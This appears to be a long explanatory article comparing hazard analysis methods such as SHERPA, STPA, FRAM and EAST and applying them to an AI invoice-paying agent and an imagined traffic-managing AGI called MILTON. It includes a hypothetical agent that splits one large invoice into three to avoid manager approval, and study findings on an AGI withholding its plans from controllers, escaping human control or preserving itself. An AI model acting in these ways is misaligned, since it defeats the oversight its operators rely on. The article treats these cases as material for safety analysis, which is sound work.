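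| 4.2 | Omitted | Clerk leaves the box empty | Bank's system rejects the payment | Immediate | Low | Low | None needed |

The list makes the work repetitive, but it also makes a gap like the missing doses less likely, because the analyst has to consider omission at almost every step.

### Dispensing medicines

Pharmacy work is fairly similar to the clerk's, since both involve copying details from a document and checking them. In *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies* (Ashour, Phipps and Ashcroft, 2022), a researcher watched staff in three English pharmacies for 12 hours and drafted an HTA. Seven experienced pharmacists corrected the draft in one group discussion, then applied SHERPA to it in three more.

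They identified 88 potential errors. Producing the labels and making the final check each accounted for 28. The most common error was omitting a check (19), followed by omitting an action (15). In total, 55 of the 88 errors involved skipping a check or action or leaving one unfinished. The pharmacists did not use 11 of the 24 error types.

One entry was a failure to check the name of the medicine. The pharmacists considered this unlikely but potentially life-threatening, and one of their remedies was a bar code scanner. They proposed 35 remedies in total. The researchers graded these on a US Department of Veterans Affairs scale, which ranks remedies higher the less they rely on human behaviour. Only five were strong, 14 were intermediate and 16 were weak. The remedies for missed checks included wall posters.

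Earlier FMEAs listed 39 failure modes in a German community pharmacy and 30 in a Serbian one. SHERPA's list is longer partly because it divides the work more finely, so it doesn't prove that the pharmacists found more danger. Ashour and colleagues also didn't set out to compare the 88 errors with mistakes the pharmacies had actually made.

Unlike the pharmacists, the two surgical teams turned their ratings into scores. They gave probability up to four points and criticality up to three, then multiplied the two, which has the same problem as the risk priority number. The results also depend on the cut-offs. Lavelle and colleagues, the tracheostomy team, counted a score of 6 as high risk, and 18 per cent of their subgoals were in the high-risk group. Lucey and colleagues counted a 6 as medium, so their operation had no high-risk steps. Under Lavelle's cut-off it would have had four, including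 failure to draw back the syringe before injecting the anaesthetic.

### Do the predicted errors happen?

Aviation researchers have tested SHERPA against experience. Harris and colleagues briefly trained eight engineering graduates, who were not experts in aviation or human factors, to use the method. They gave the graduates an HTA of an automatic landing at New Orleans in a modern airliner, photographs of the controls, and a demonstration on a flight simulator program. The graduates predicted errors twice, four weeks apart.

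Separately, the researchers sent a questionnaire to pilots of the same aircraft at three British airlines. The 46 who replied in time reported 57 types of error that they had made or knew a colleague had made. Between them, the graduates had predicted 52 of these, a hit rate of 91 per cent. They also predicted four errors that no pilot reported, out of 183 that they could have wrongly predicted, a false alarm rate of about 2 per cent.

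Some predictions were very specific. One was that a pilot would dial the desired airspeed into the heading knob, so that the autopilot would try to turn the aircraft towards the compass heading with the same number as the speed. Of the pilots who replied, 78 per cent said they had used the heading knob by mistake when they meant to adjust the speed.

The test was easy, though. The landing was entirely normal, and the researchers based much of the questionnaire on the same HTA they gave the graduates, so the pilots were mostly answering questions about errors the HTA already suggested. The pilots could add others, and the researchers also drew on flights and interviews, but an error from outside the described task was less likely to appear in either list.

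Individual graduates did much worse than the group. Harris and colleagues score accuracy as

sensitivity = (hit rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The pooled predictions score about 0.95, whereas the average graduate scored 0.68 the first time and 0.71 the second. From the published counts, a typical graduate found a little over half of the errors at the first attempt and about 65 per cent at the second. The false alarm rate was around 20 per cent both times.

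The gap between the group and its members is hard to interpret. If pooling means accepting every prediction that anyone made, it can't reduce the number of false alarms, yet individual graduates had between 27 and 116 and the whole group had four. The individual counts also add up to more possible errors than the pooled ones, so the two sets of figures must use different units, and the paper doesn't explain the change. The improvement in hits from using several analysts is believable, but the very low false alarm rate is less credible.

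Later work suggests that the list of errors matters as much as the number of analysts. Stanton, Harris and colleagues describe the Human Error Template, a method made for aircraft cockpits, in *Predicting design-induced error in the cockpit*. *Predicting pilot error on the flight deck* tested the template against three other methods on an approach and landing, and analysts who used the template made the most accurate predictions. Pooling several analysts and methods was more accurate than the other three methods but no more accurate than the template. If analysts need a separate list of errors for pilots, they will probably need a different one for AI agents.

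### The agent takes over from the clerk

When an AI agent does the clerk's job, the goals at the top of the tree still apply. The company still wants to pay the right amount, once, for things it ordered, and HTA allows for different routes to the same goal. The steps at the bottom are less certain to apply. A clerk mostly follows the company's procedure, so an observer can watch for departures from it, but an agent may break the task down in its own way and change that breakdown from one day to the next. For example, it might write a short program that pays fifty invoices at once. Nobody would then carry out step 4.2, and the analyst's three rows for it would be useless.

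Human work that varies is also hard to analyze this way. Lucey and colleagues chose carpal tunnel surgery because it follows a well-known sequence, and they caution that the approach is hard to apply to emergencies and to complex operations that surgeons perform in many different ways. When an AI agent plans each job from scratch, its work is more like an emergency than a carpal tunnel operation.

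The error types were also written with people in mind. Some apply to the agent without change, since it can omit a check or retrieve the wrong order. But the causes may differ, and so may the remedies. The pharmacists blamed omitted actions mainly on distractions such as a ringing telephone, which wouldn't distract a language model, and a poster on the wall wouldn't help it. A model can also invent a plausible order number that appears in no document. An analyst could record this as "wrong information obtained", but the usual remedies for misreading, such as larger print, wouldn't prevent it. The remedies that transfer best are those that don't depend on the worker, such as a bank system that blocks unknown accounts, which works equally well on a clerk and an agent.

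Human error analysis often assumes good faith too, and in aviation this assumption is explicit. The US rule on cockpit design, eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires equipment to help crews manage errors that designers can reasonably expect, but excludes errors that result from malicious intent or recklessness. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's version, in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, also refers to crews acting "in good faith". The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's guide (GAMA, 2024) limits its certification method to errors of commission and omission by a qualified crew. These limits are sensible for pilots, who are selected, trained and licensed, and who usually share the risk of a crash.

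An agent could cause trouble without malice or any error on the list. Suppose a supplier is about to bill the company 24,000 dollars. The agent has instructions to pay on time, and managers often take a week to approve large invoices, so the agent emails the supplier to ask for three invoices of 8,000 dollars instead. It reads each one correctly, matches it to part of the order, confirms that nobody has paid it and compares the bank details. None of the invoices exceeds 10,000 dollars, so plan 0 doesn't require approval, and the agent pays and records all three.

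The agent has defeated the purpose of step 3, which was to have a manager look at every large purchase. An analyst who applied SHERPA to each bottom-level step would find nothing wrong, because every step is correct. The result at the top of the tree is also correct, since the supplier was paid the right amount, once, for things the company ordered.

The tree is partly at fault because "Get approval" names an activity, whereas Annett recommends stating goals as conditions that someone can check. If the analyst had written "a manager has approved every purchase above 10,000 dollars", the three invoices would clearly have violated that condition. Annett also tells analysts to agree the goals with everyone who has a stake in the task, and to ask what might happen as well as what should. A finance manager might well have thought of split invoices, since dishonest employees use the same trick.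 HTA can therefore cover this case, while SHERPA is likely to miss it because it looks for errors within single steps. But the analyst has to know which purposes to write down, and people leave many unstated because a human clerk would understand them anyway.

### Reading the agent's own plan

Although an agent chooses its own steps, its software can log its plan and every action it takes, which gives an analyst more information than observing a clerk would. The analyst could build the task tree from this log and examine it level by level.

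Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, did something close to this with agents that use websites. They used 104 tasks on live sites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the user's home store. They separated three abilities: planning subgoals, carrying out each subgoal by clicking and typing, and replanning after a failure. They built human reference plans from the essential stages that experts had already marked for each task. The main model was GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, which also judged whether the agents had succeeded. The researchers checked a sample of its judgements by hand.

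The agents' plans resembled the human ones but were longer, averaging 5.5 subgoals compared with 3.0. When the agents planned in ordinary language, 61 per cent of the human steps had a direct match in the agent's plan. The agents split another 30 per cent into smaller steps, covered 6 per cent only in part and left out 4 per cent. Of the agents' own steps, 29 per cent had no match in the human plan. Using a formal planning language, which specifies what must be true before and after each step, reduced this to 15 per cent.

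The researchers gave the agents the human plans to test execution separately from planning. GPT-5 nano still completed only 36 per cent of the tasks, while Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17 per cent. Because the plans were sound, most of the remaining failures had to be failures of execution. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32 per cent of its direct jumps to a web address led to pages that didn't exist. In about 10 per cent of failures, it repeated the same action more than three times.

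These were small, cheap models, so their success rates are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. Separating the levels is more useful than the percentages because it helps an analyst decide where to apply a remedy. For example, a better plan wouldn't have helped an agent that kept clicking a dead button. The failure types would also be a starting point for a list of agent errors, since "invented address" and "repeated an action that had no effect" describe these models better than "misaligned" does.

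Some results are less encouraging for comparing an agent's log with a human-made HTA. The agents succeeded substantially more often when they could make one new plan after a failure, but they did so partly by moving away from the tree that a human analyst would have drawn. In ordinary language, direct matches with the human plans fell from 61 to 56 per cent, and the share of agents' steps with no human counterpart rose from 29 to 35 per cent.

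Departures from the human plan are therefore a weak warning sign. The agents most often departed from it by splitting one human step into several, which usually just added harmless detail. An agent that turned one invoice into three could look much the same in a log. An analyst who investigated every split would have to find the dangerous one among many false alarms.

Checking the goal itself avoids this difficulty. The company can add up all the invoices for each order, whatever steps the agent took, and confirm that a manager approved every total above $10,000. It should take the figures from the bank and the suppliers rather than from its own accounts, because the agent writes the entries there.

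## What do methods that model control and information flow add?

An analyst who looks for broken parts or mistaken steps can easily miss problems like the split invoices. A newer group of methods starts instead from who controls what and who needs to know what. The best known is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers at MIT developed.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson argues for STPA using the example of a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after a maintenance stop and warming its reactors with liquid ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst pellets, producing gas and raising the pressure. Liquid in another vessel then rose above its limit, so an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which also trapped the gas. The operators thought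 the reactor was starting too slowly and added heat, and it exploded.

No physical safeguard failed before the vessels burst. The automatic system worked as designed, and the operators shared the designers' belief that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests.

Leveson concludes that engineers should treat safety as a problem of control, and that component failure is only one way to lose control. In her model, a controller, which can be a person, a program or a management team, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller acts on its beliefs about the state of the process, called its process model. The Moerdijk operators had a false process model, partly because the reactors had too few temperature sensors and the displays did not show how fast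 the temperature was rising. In her view, software makes such accidents more common because it rarely breaks and instead does what its developers intended in circumstances they did not foresee.

The older methods are less narrow than this criticism suggests. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a form of FMEA for software in which the failure mode can be wrong behaviour, such as brakes that come on when they are not needed. A HAZOP team would also have routinely asked about "more pressure" at Moerdijk. It might have dismissed the answer because everyone believed the reaction was impossible, but an STPA team with the same belief might have dismissed it too.

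Leveson calls HAZOP very powerful and presents her approach as an extension of the older methods. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, process safety specialists Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees a complete list of hazards, and they call for a system approach.

### The invoice agent in four steps

STPA has four steps, and Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, provide templates for each.

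**Losses and hazards.** The company decides that it wants to avoid losing money and losing its suppliers' trust. The analyst then looks for states of the system that could lead to those losses:

- H1: a payment that the company does not owe is under way
- H2: an invoice remains unpaid after its due date
- H3: payment for a purchase above 10,000 dollars is under way without a manager's approval

The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint, such as "the company must not pay for a purchase above 10,000 dollars until a manager has approved it". Another constraint covers what should happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For H1 and H3, someone who can recall the payment must hear about it at once.

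**Control structure.** Next, the analyst draws the controllers, their commands and their feedback. The drawing for this company is small enough to fit in a table:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Agent | Approve or reject a large invoice | Approval requests, weekly review of payments |
| Agent | Bank's payment system | Release payment | Bank's confirmations |

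**Unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because the controller gives it, doesn't give it, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for the wrong length of time. For "release payment", the analyst might write:

| Not giving the command | Giving the command | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|
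| Agent does not release payment when a valid invoice is due (H2) | Agent releases payment when the bank details are forged (H1) | Agent releases payment for a large purchase before the manager answers (H3) | Agent stops partway through a batch of invoices that are due (H2) |
| | Agent releases payment when someone has already paid the invoice (H1) | Agent releases payment after the due date (H2) | Agent continues monthly payments after the company cancels a contract (H1) |
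| | Agent releases payment when the invoice is part of a larger purchase that needs approval and has none (H3) | | |

Every entry includes a context because a command can be safe in one situation and unsafe in another. The split invoices appear in the second column even though the agent pays each one correctly. But the analyst finds them only because H3 refers to purchases. If H3 had referred to invoices above 10,000 dollars, the analyst would probably have missed them, just as the task analysis did because its goal was badly worded.

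**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst asks how each unsafe control action could come about. Thomas and colleagues sort the answers into four classes, according to where the control loop goes wrong. For the split purchase, they could be:

- *The controller decides badly on correct information.* The agent can see that three invoices belong to one order, but its instructions mention only invoices and stress paying on time.
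- *The feedback is wrong or missing.* The accounts software shows the agent one invoice at a time, so the agent cannot see the total for the order.
- *The process receives a command that the controller did not give.* The agent is waiting for approval, but an instruction from an earlier attempt is still in the bank's queue.
- *The process acts without a command.* The bank pays under a standing order that everyone has forgotten.

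Each scenario needs a different remedy. Clearer instructions would help with the first scenario but not with an old instruction in the bank's queue.

The control structure also reveals a hazard that the FMEA and the task analysis missed. Suppose a supplier phones to report that hackers are sending invoices from its email account. The company wants the agent to stop paying that supplier, but the manager can only approve or reject large invoices, and nobody else has a command that stops the agent. The earlier analyses covered only failures in the five steps, none of which was a stop command. The FMEA prompt "failing to stop on time" comes close, but it draws attention to an agent that keeps going when it should stop, rather than a company that has no way to stop it.

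SHERPA was better at finding small slips, such as comparing only the last four digits of an account number. Its list includes "incomplete" for every checking step, so the analyst was unlikely to miss this slip. In STPA, the same slip is one of many possible reasons for a bad decision by the controller. Thomas and colleagues give examples of such reasons from past projects, but warn that the examples are not a checklist.

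### Ordinary variation and broken links

An analyst using STPA still looks for unsafe commands. In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, the analyst instead studies how work normally varies and how several harmless variations could combine to cause harm.

The analyst first describes the work as a set of functions, meaning things that people or machines do. Each function has up to six aspects, shown here for the manager's part of the invoice job:

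| Aspect | What it means | "Approve a large invoice" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it works on | The agent's request |
| Output | What the function produces | An approval or a refusal |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The invoice matches an order |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The manager's time |
| Control | What guides or limits it | The company's spending rules |
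| Time | When it must happen, or how long it may take | The due date |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one is an aspect of the other. For example, the manager's approval is a precondition for releasing a large payment. The analyst asks how the output of each function usually varies, mainly in timing and precision, and traces the effects of that variation through the couplings.

Suppose suppliers send most of their invoices at the end of the month, so the agent sends the manager thirty requests in a day instead of three. The manager has less time for each and reads only the agent's summary, which usually leaves out the bank details because they rarely change. Each of these changes is ordinary, but together they make a forged invoice much more likely to get through. Hollnagel took the word "resonance" from physics, where small pushes at the right moments can make a swing go very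 high. Spreading out the due dates might reduce the variation without correcting anyone's mistake.

Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) describes a system as three networks. The task network shows how activities are connected, the social network shows which people and machines communicate, and the information network shows how the pieces of information they use are related. For the invoice job, the information network would link the amount to the order, and the order to the manager's approval.

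In *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, Stanton and Harvey adapted EAST to predict risks by adding "broken links" (EAST-BL). They argue that the idea of human error fits poorly with sociotechnical systems, in which people, organisations and technology do a job together. The analyst breaks one link at a time and asks what would happen if a given piece of information was not passed on, rather than checking each step against a list of errors.

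In the invoice example, the link from the manager to the agent carries approvals, refusals and changes to the spending limit. If an approval is lost, the supplier has to wait. A lost refusal is worse if the agent's instructions treat a week of silence as consent, because the agent will then pay despite the refusal. If the agent isn't told about a lower limit, it will keep paying under the old one. SHERPA also has an error type for information that a worker fails to communicate, but the analyst applies it only to steps already classified as communication, while in EAST-BL the analyst examines every link.

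This can take a long time. A system with a supplier, an agent, a manager, a bookkeeper and a bank has up to 20 one-way links. If each link could carry ten pieces of information, the analyst would have 200 questions to answer. Breaking links also tests only for information that fails to arrive, so it would miss a forged invoice that arrives intact. *Distributed situational awareness (DSA) in sociotechnical systems (STS)* (Stanton, 2023) uses broken links to look forward and broken nodes to look back. To break a node, the analyst removes an item instead of a connection.

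Two related methods also appear in work on AGI. Work Domain Analysis describes a system in levels, from its purposes down to its physical objects. In the broken-nodes version, the analyst removes each item in turn and traces which functions and purposes are impaired. In the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS), the analyst applies a list of risk types to each task in a network, then asks how a problem in one task would affect the tasks connected to it. The review *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* covers several of these methods and argues that human factors specialists should look beyond individual errors to how whole systems fail.

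### Do the newer methods find more?

Few studies have tested the newer methods against the older ones. The comparison that Leveson considers the most scientific took place at a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP on a unit that removes carbon dioxide and recommended 436 actions. The team missed the need to cut off a supply of seal gas when a reactor called the methanator shut down, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team later analysed the same unit without knowing about the fire. It had less than half as many members as the HAZOP team and less than half the time, but it identified the causes of the fire.

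This result is impressive, but the choice of case favoured STPA. The HAZOP team had already failed to predict the accident used in the comparison, so the STPA team could not do worse on it. A fairer test would include accidents in systems that had been analysed with STPA. Leveson also lists eleven kinds of problem that the HAZOP did not consider adequately, but gives no such list for the STPA.

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. They concluded that the two methods gave similar results. But their lists of hazards differ a good deal. STPA produced 22 hazards, of which 11 had a counterpart in the FMEA. The FMEA produced 21 hazards, including 8 that STPA missed. (Their diagram shows only 9 hazards unique to STPA, apparently because two of the STPA hazards each matched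 two FMEA entries.)

Some of the differences are what Leveson would expect. Six of the eight hazards that only the FMEA found involved component failures, and none involved interactions between components. STPA also gave more detailed causes, especially for signals that arrive late or not at all. But both methods were good at finding software hazards, and neither found any hazards involving human error, perhaps because the driver does little to operate the system.

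It is hard to know how much of this is due to the methods. The STPA and FMEA lists for the car overlapped more than the two hospital teams' FMEA lists did. This comparison is rough because the systems were very different, but it suggests that a single analysis by each method can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analysts.

Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA also has no step for ranking what it finds. It therefore avoids the dubious arithmetic of risk priority numbers, but a team with hundreds of unsafe control actions still has to decide which to deal with first.

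### STPA at Google

Google has used STPA on systems made entirely of software, which makes its experience more relevant to AI agents than an analysis of a fertilizer plant. Google first tried the method in 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), whose main example is the program that puts road closures on Google Maps.

An outside organisation sends Google a full list of closed roads. Google's program compares each new list with the previous one and sends only the differences to Maps. Suppose 25th Street appears on the list for the first time, but the command to close it never reaches Maps. The next list also includes 25th Street, so the program finds no difference and does not resend the command, and Maps still shows the road as open. Klein and colleagues stress that every component operated as designed. The design assumed that Maps matched the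 previous list, and the program received no feedback that could reveal a mismatch. The revised design gives the program feedback on which closures Maps shows.

The team used STPA to find this flaw in a design that had already passed review. Thomas and colleagues report that the analysis took 26 hours of engineers' time, found seven critical flaws and prevented a major outage. They estimate that finding the flaws during testing or after launch would have taken weeks or months.

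Feedback was also the problem in a real outage in 2021, which Google's engineers describe in an article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals. A program at Google reduces the computing quota of any service that regularly uses less than its share. It received a usage figure for one critical service that was much too low and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a warning, and the service went down when the reduction took effect.

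During those weeks the system was in a hazardous state but had not yet caused any loss, and a single message to the right engineer could have prevented the outage. The engineers had worked hard on the rule for adjusting quotas, but they understood the figures it used less well. The USENIX article describes this as a common pattern at Google, and reports that STPA has found hundreds of scenarios there, with each analysis taking some engineer-weeks.

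These accounts come from people who promote STPA within the company. They don't report how many outages occurred in systems that had been analyzed with STPA, or what the same engineers would have found in another 26 hours of ordinary design review. The flaw in Maps was real, and a reader can follow how it would cause harm. The claim that STPA saves money is harder to judge because it depends on the cost of an outage that never happened.

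### What the analysts need to learn

STPA is also hard to learn. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that two days of training were not enough to teach engineers to draw a useful control structure. The hardest part was choosing the right level of detail, since a typical structure for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, while the software it represents may have millions of lines of code. Only about half of those who registered for a later three-day workshop on the whole method attended, and most attendees did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. Google now plans to have engineers start the analysis themselves, with an expert joining later.

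*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes what can happen without an expert. It audits a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system, with disappointing results. Thomas and Young scored the project on 70 items from an industry standard, using a scale from 0 ("not addressed") to 3 ("fully addressed"). The project scored 0 on 57 items, 1 on ten and 2 on one, and the other two did not apply.

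Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for carrying out and checking the work. The engineers were talented and used STPA's terms, but they skipped most of the required activities. The score is somewhat harsh, because the standard appeared only in March 2025. The audit covers only one project, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

Thomas helped to develop STPA, and if his explanation is right, the method is not to blame. Leveson makes a similar argument about published comparisons, many of which she discounts because the STPA teams were inexperienced. Both may be right about the cases they discuss. But if supporters blame every poor result on poor execution, no result can count against the method. The distinction between a flawed method and poor execution matters less to a company deciding whether to use STPA than to researchers,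 because a method that capable engineers often apply badly will often give bad results. Thomas and Young recommend two to five days of teaching, followed by a first project with a facilitator. They say the US Air Force followed these steps in one or two weeks before flight-testing an aircraft flown by AI.

### Can a language model do the analysis?

Much of this work is repetitive, so researchers have tried giving it to language models. Early results were poor when the models worked alone. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to carry out STPA and FRAM. Both models failed to use systems thinking and to follow up on their own earlier answers. Failing to follow up is a serious problem in STPA, because the unsafe control actions depend on the control structure, and the scenarios depend on the unsafe control actions.

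Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram of pipes and instruments and compared their worksheets with one written by experts. All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' version, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the models' accident scenarios made sense. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards and listed few other kinds of protection. A manager who skimmed one of these worksheets could easily mistake it for expert work, and the low cost, about one cent per worksheet for the cheapest model, would make it very tempting to use.

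Other trials have kept people involved. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used a language model for the early stages of a HAZOP on a portable water production system. They guided it with worked examples and a series of prompts, and had experts on the system review its output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. They present the model as an aid to the usual process and advise caution about where to use it. The Chemical Engineer's *AI’s Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes a trial of the HAZOP.AI tool. Better prompts greatly improved the results within a week, but the tool always produced a few failure modes that were not credible, or conclusions that it could not have drawn from the information it had.

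The models that Lee and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* covers a wider range of models and uses them in a more controlled way. In that study, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that divides the work between ordinary software and a language model. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. The software then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a type, much as SHERPA's list prevents an analyst from forgetting to consider omissions.

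Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself. They found hazards such as an unlogged call to the model, a report issued with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. They used this work to write 21 principles for the tool's analyses and 8 for the machinery around the model.

When the tool analysed its own design, a strong pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, covered 18 of the 21 principles and all 8 machinery principles. A weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, covered 12 and 3. The models' instructions already contained all 29 principles, so these results don't show whether the models could work them out for themselves. The researchers also measured coverage by searching for keywords, which favours longer reports. When they gave the weaker pair a longer description of the same tool, its coverage of the machinery principles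 rose from 3 to 8. With no principles in its instructions, the pair covered 6.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that instructions matter. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a safety standard or dropping a type of unsafe control action. Giving the tool the 21 principles for its analyses raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 on a scale from 0 to 2. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

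The amount of analysis still depended heavily on the model. With the same settings and system, one model listed 48 unsafe control actions and another listed 248. Tetteh and colleagues had no safety engineers score the results, so nobody knows how many of the extra 200 were useful. An earlier experiment had found that coverage increased with stronger principles, but they report that this effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment under more controlled conditions.

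The software creates blank entries only for the controllers and commands that the model has listed, so the table is guaranteed to be complete only for those. If the model described the invoice company as it stands, with a manager who can only approve or reject large invoices, the software would create no entry for stopping the agent. The model could fill in every entry correctly, and the company would still have no way to stop the payments on a Friday afternoon.

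## What did analysts find when they assessed an AGI that did not exist?

Analysts had no AGI to observe in the early 2020s, so those who wanted to apply these methods to AGI first had to describe an imagined system. Human factors specialists call a description of a future system an envisioned world if it is detailed enough to analyse. Planners have used envisioned worlds in business, technology and space travel.

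Analysts need four things before they start: the system's boundary, its purpose, its parts and a record of past failures. In an envisioned world, they can decide the first three themselves, but they can't invent a useful record of failures. They also have no real system to check their description against. An analyst who misdescribes a pharmacy can go back and watch the staff again, but a mistake in describing an AGI may go uncorrected for decades.

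One research group, based mainly at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, has used imagined systems to study AGI several times.

### A machine from a book

Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021), in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, took their AGI from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). In the book, a secretive team at a technology company builds an AI called Prometheus and uses it to make money and eventually to take over the world. Tegmark worries about the intelligence of such systems rather than any malevolence, according to The Conversation's *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence*.

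Salmon, Carden and Hancock sorted human factors methods into 15 categories and considered what each could contribute to the design of a system like Prometheus. They concluded that all 15 could help, although some methods would need extending.

This is an argument for involving human factors specialists in AGI design, not a risk assessment. Finding that every category can contribute also gives a developer little guidance on where to start. To find specific risks, the group needed an AGI with a job, supervisors and a list of the information it would send and receive.

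### An AGI that runs the roads

In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) imagined an AGI that manages the roads of one Australian state around 2050. They called it MILTON, short for Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network. The state government owns it and has given it four goals: safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability and economic performance. MILTON controls autonomous vehicles, road signs, surveillance systems and other AI agents. Some people still drive their own cars on the same roads. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors MILTON.

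Roads are a plausible place for such a system. About 1.35 million people a year were dying on the world's roads, according to a World Health Organization figure quoted in the study, so a government might adopt anything that seemed likely to reduce deaths.

The researchers built this world in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which functions of today's road system an AGI could take over. In the other two, they used Work Domain Analysis to describe MILTON. They drew on an existing model of who controls what on Australian roads and on their own experience in road safety research.

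Six of the eight authors then met for two days and drew the three networks that EAST requires. The task network has five main tasks, which they divided into 37 subtasks:

- operating the road system
- monitoring the road system
- operating the AGI
- managing the AGI
- managing public relations

People monitor only one of these tasks, managing the AGI. The social network has 33 agents, including MILTON, cyclists, police, insurers and phone apps. The information network has 41 kinds of information, from traffic status to MILTON's "imagination", the team's term for MILTON's simulations of different courses of action.

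Four authors combined the networks to show what information should pass along each link. McLean then broke the links, and Salmon reviewed his work, followed by the other authors. They identified 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents.

### One broken link from start to finish

The social network has a link from MILTON to its controllers, the people who supervise it. The combined network places "AGI plans", one of the 41 kinds of information, on this link because the controllers need to know what MILTON intends to do. The analyst removes the plans from the link and asks what would happen.

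In the outcome the team recorded, the controllers do not know what MILTON is planning. They cannot check whether its plans match the ones they programmed, so they cannot keep an appropriate level of control. The team classified this as a risk of MILTON removing itself from human control.

A designer could use this result to see that the controllers must receive the plans, and to add an alarm for when the plans stop arriving. But the result doesn't establish why they stopped. McLean and colleagues allow for both a failed cable and MILTON withholding the plans, and a second cable would solve only the first problem. The analysis would also miss false plans that arrive on time.

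Most of the published examples are more mundane. In one, MILTON doesn't send crash data to vehicle manufacturers, so they fail to design safer cars. A road authority with an ordinary database could cause the same harm.

### 21 risks out of 363

The researchers labelled each risk by what it threatened, and many risks received more than one label. The totals in the last column are sums of the published counts.

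| What the risk concerns | Task links | Agent links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | none reported | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Removal from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation of MILTON | 1 | 2 | 3 |

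Removal from human control, the danger that dominates most writing about AGI, accounts for 21 of the 363 risks, or about 6 per cent. The team did not rate the risks for likelihood or severity, so this percentage does not measure how much of the danger comes from loss of control. One AGI beyond anyone's control could matter more than hundreds of traffic jams.

The number is small mostly because of the method. Every row starts with information that fails to arrive, so usually someone lacks something they needed. This becomes a problem of control only when people need the missing information to supervise MILTON. Five of the six published examples of removal from control involve the link from MILTON to its controllers.

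The total of 363 also depends on how finely the team divided the information. If they had split "traffic status" into speed, volume and queue length, the list would have had more rows about congestion and a smaller share about control, even though MILTON would have been equally dangerous.

The same problem affects what McLean and colleagues call a core finding, that missing information could harm MILTON's ability to learn and improve. They coded whether each risk would impede improvement of MILTON, the road system, or both. Of the 363 risks, 362 received one of these codes (all 141 task risks and 221 of the 222 agent risks), so the codes don't help anyone choose between them. The codes restate the starting assumption, since depriving a system of information will nearly always make it harder to improve something.

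The list also covers only a small part of the imagined system. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that they left out interactions between agents other than MILTON, such as those between road users and autonomous vehicles. Their description of the social network is slightly confusing, because they state that it contains only MILTON's links, but 33 agents would then have at most 64 one-way links, and they report 546. They probably mapped all the links but broke only MILTON's.

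According to the published figures, MILTON sends information to 19 of the other 32 agents and receives it from 12. That makes 31 links, so the 222 agent risks would average about seven per link. If the other 515 links produced risks at the same rate, the full list would have nearly 4,000. This is a crude estimate, but it explains why a team might stop at MILTON's own links.

The omission matters more as AI agents interact more with one another. In *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, Salmon later complained that researchers had done little work on interactions between AI technologies and the risks they create. In the MILTON study, such interactions would include an autonomous vehicle getting bad data from a roadside camera without MILTON's involvement.

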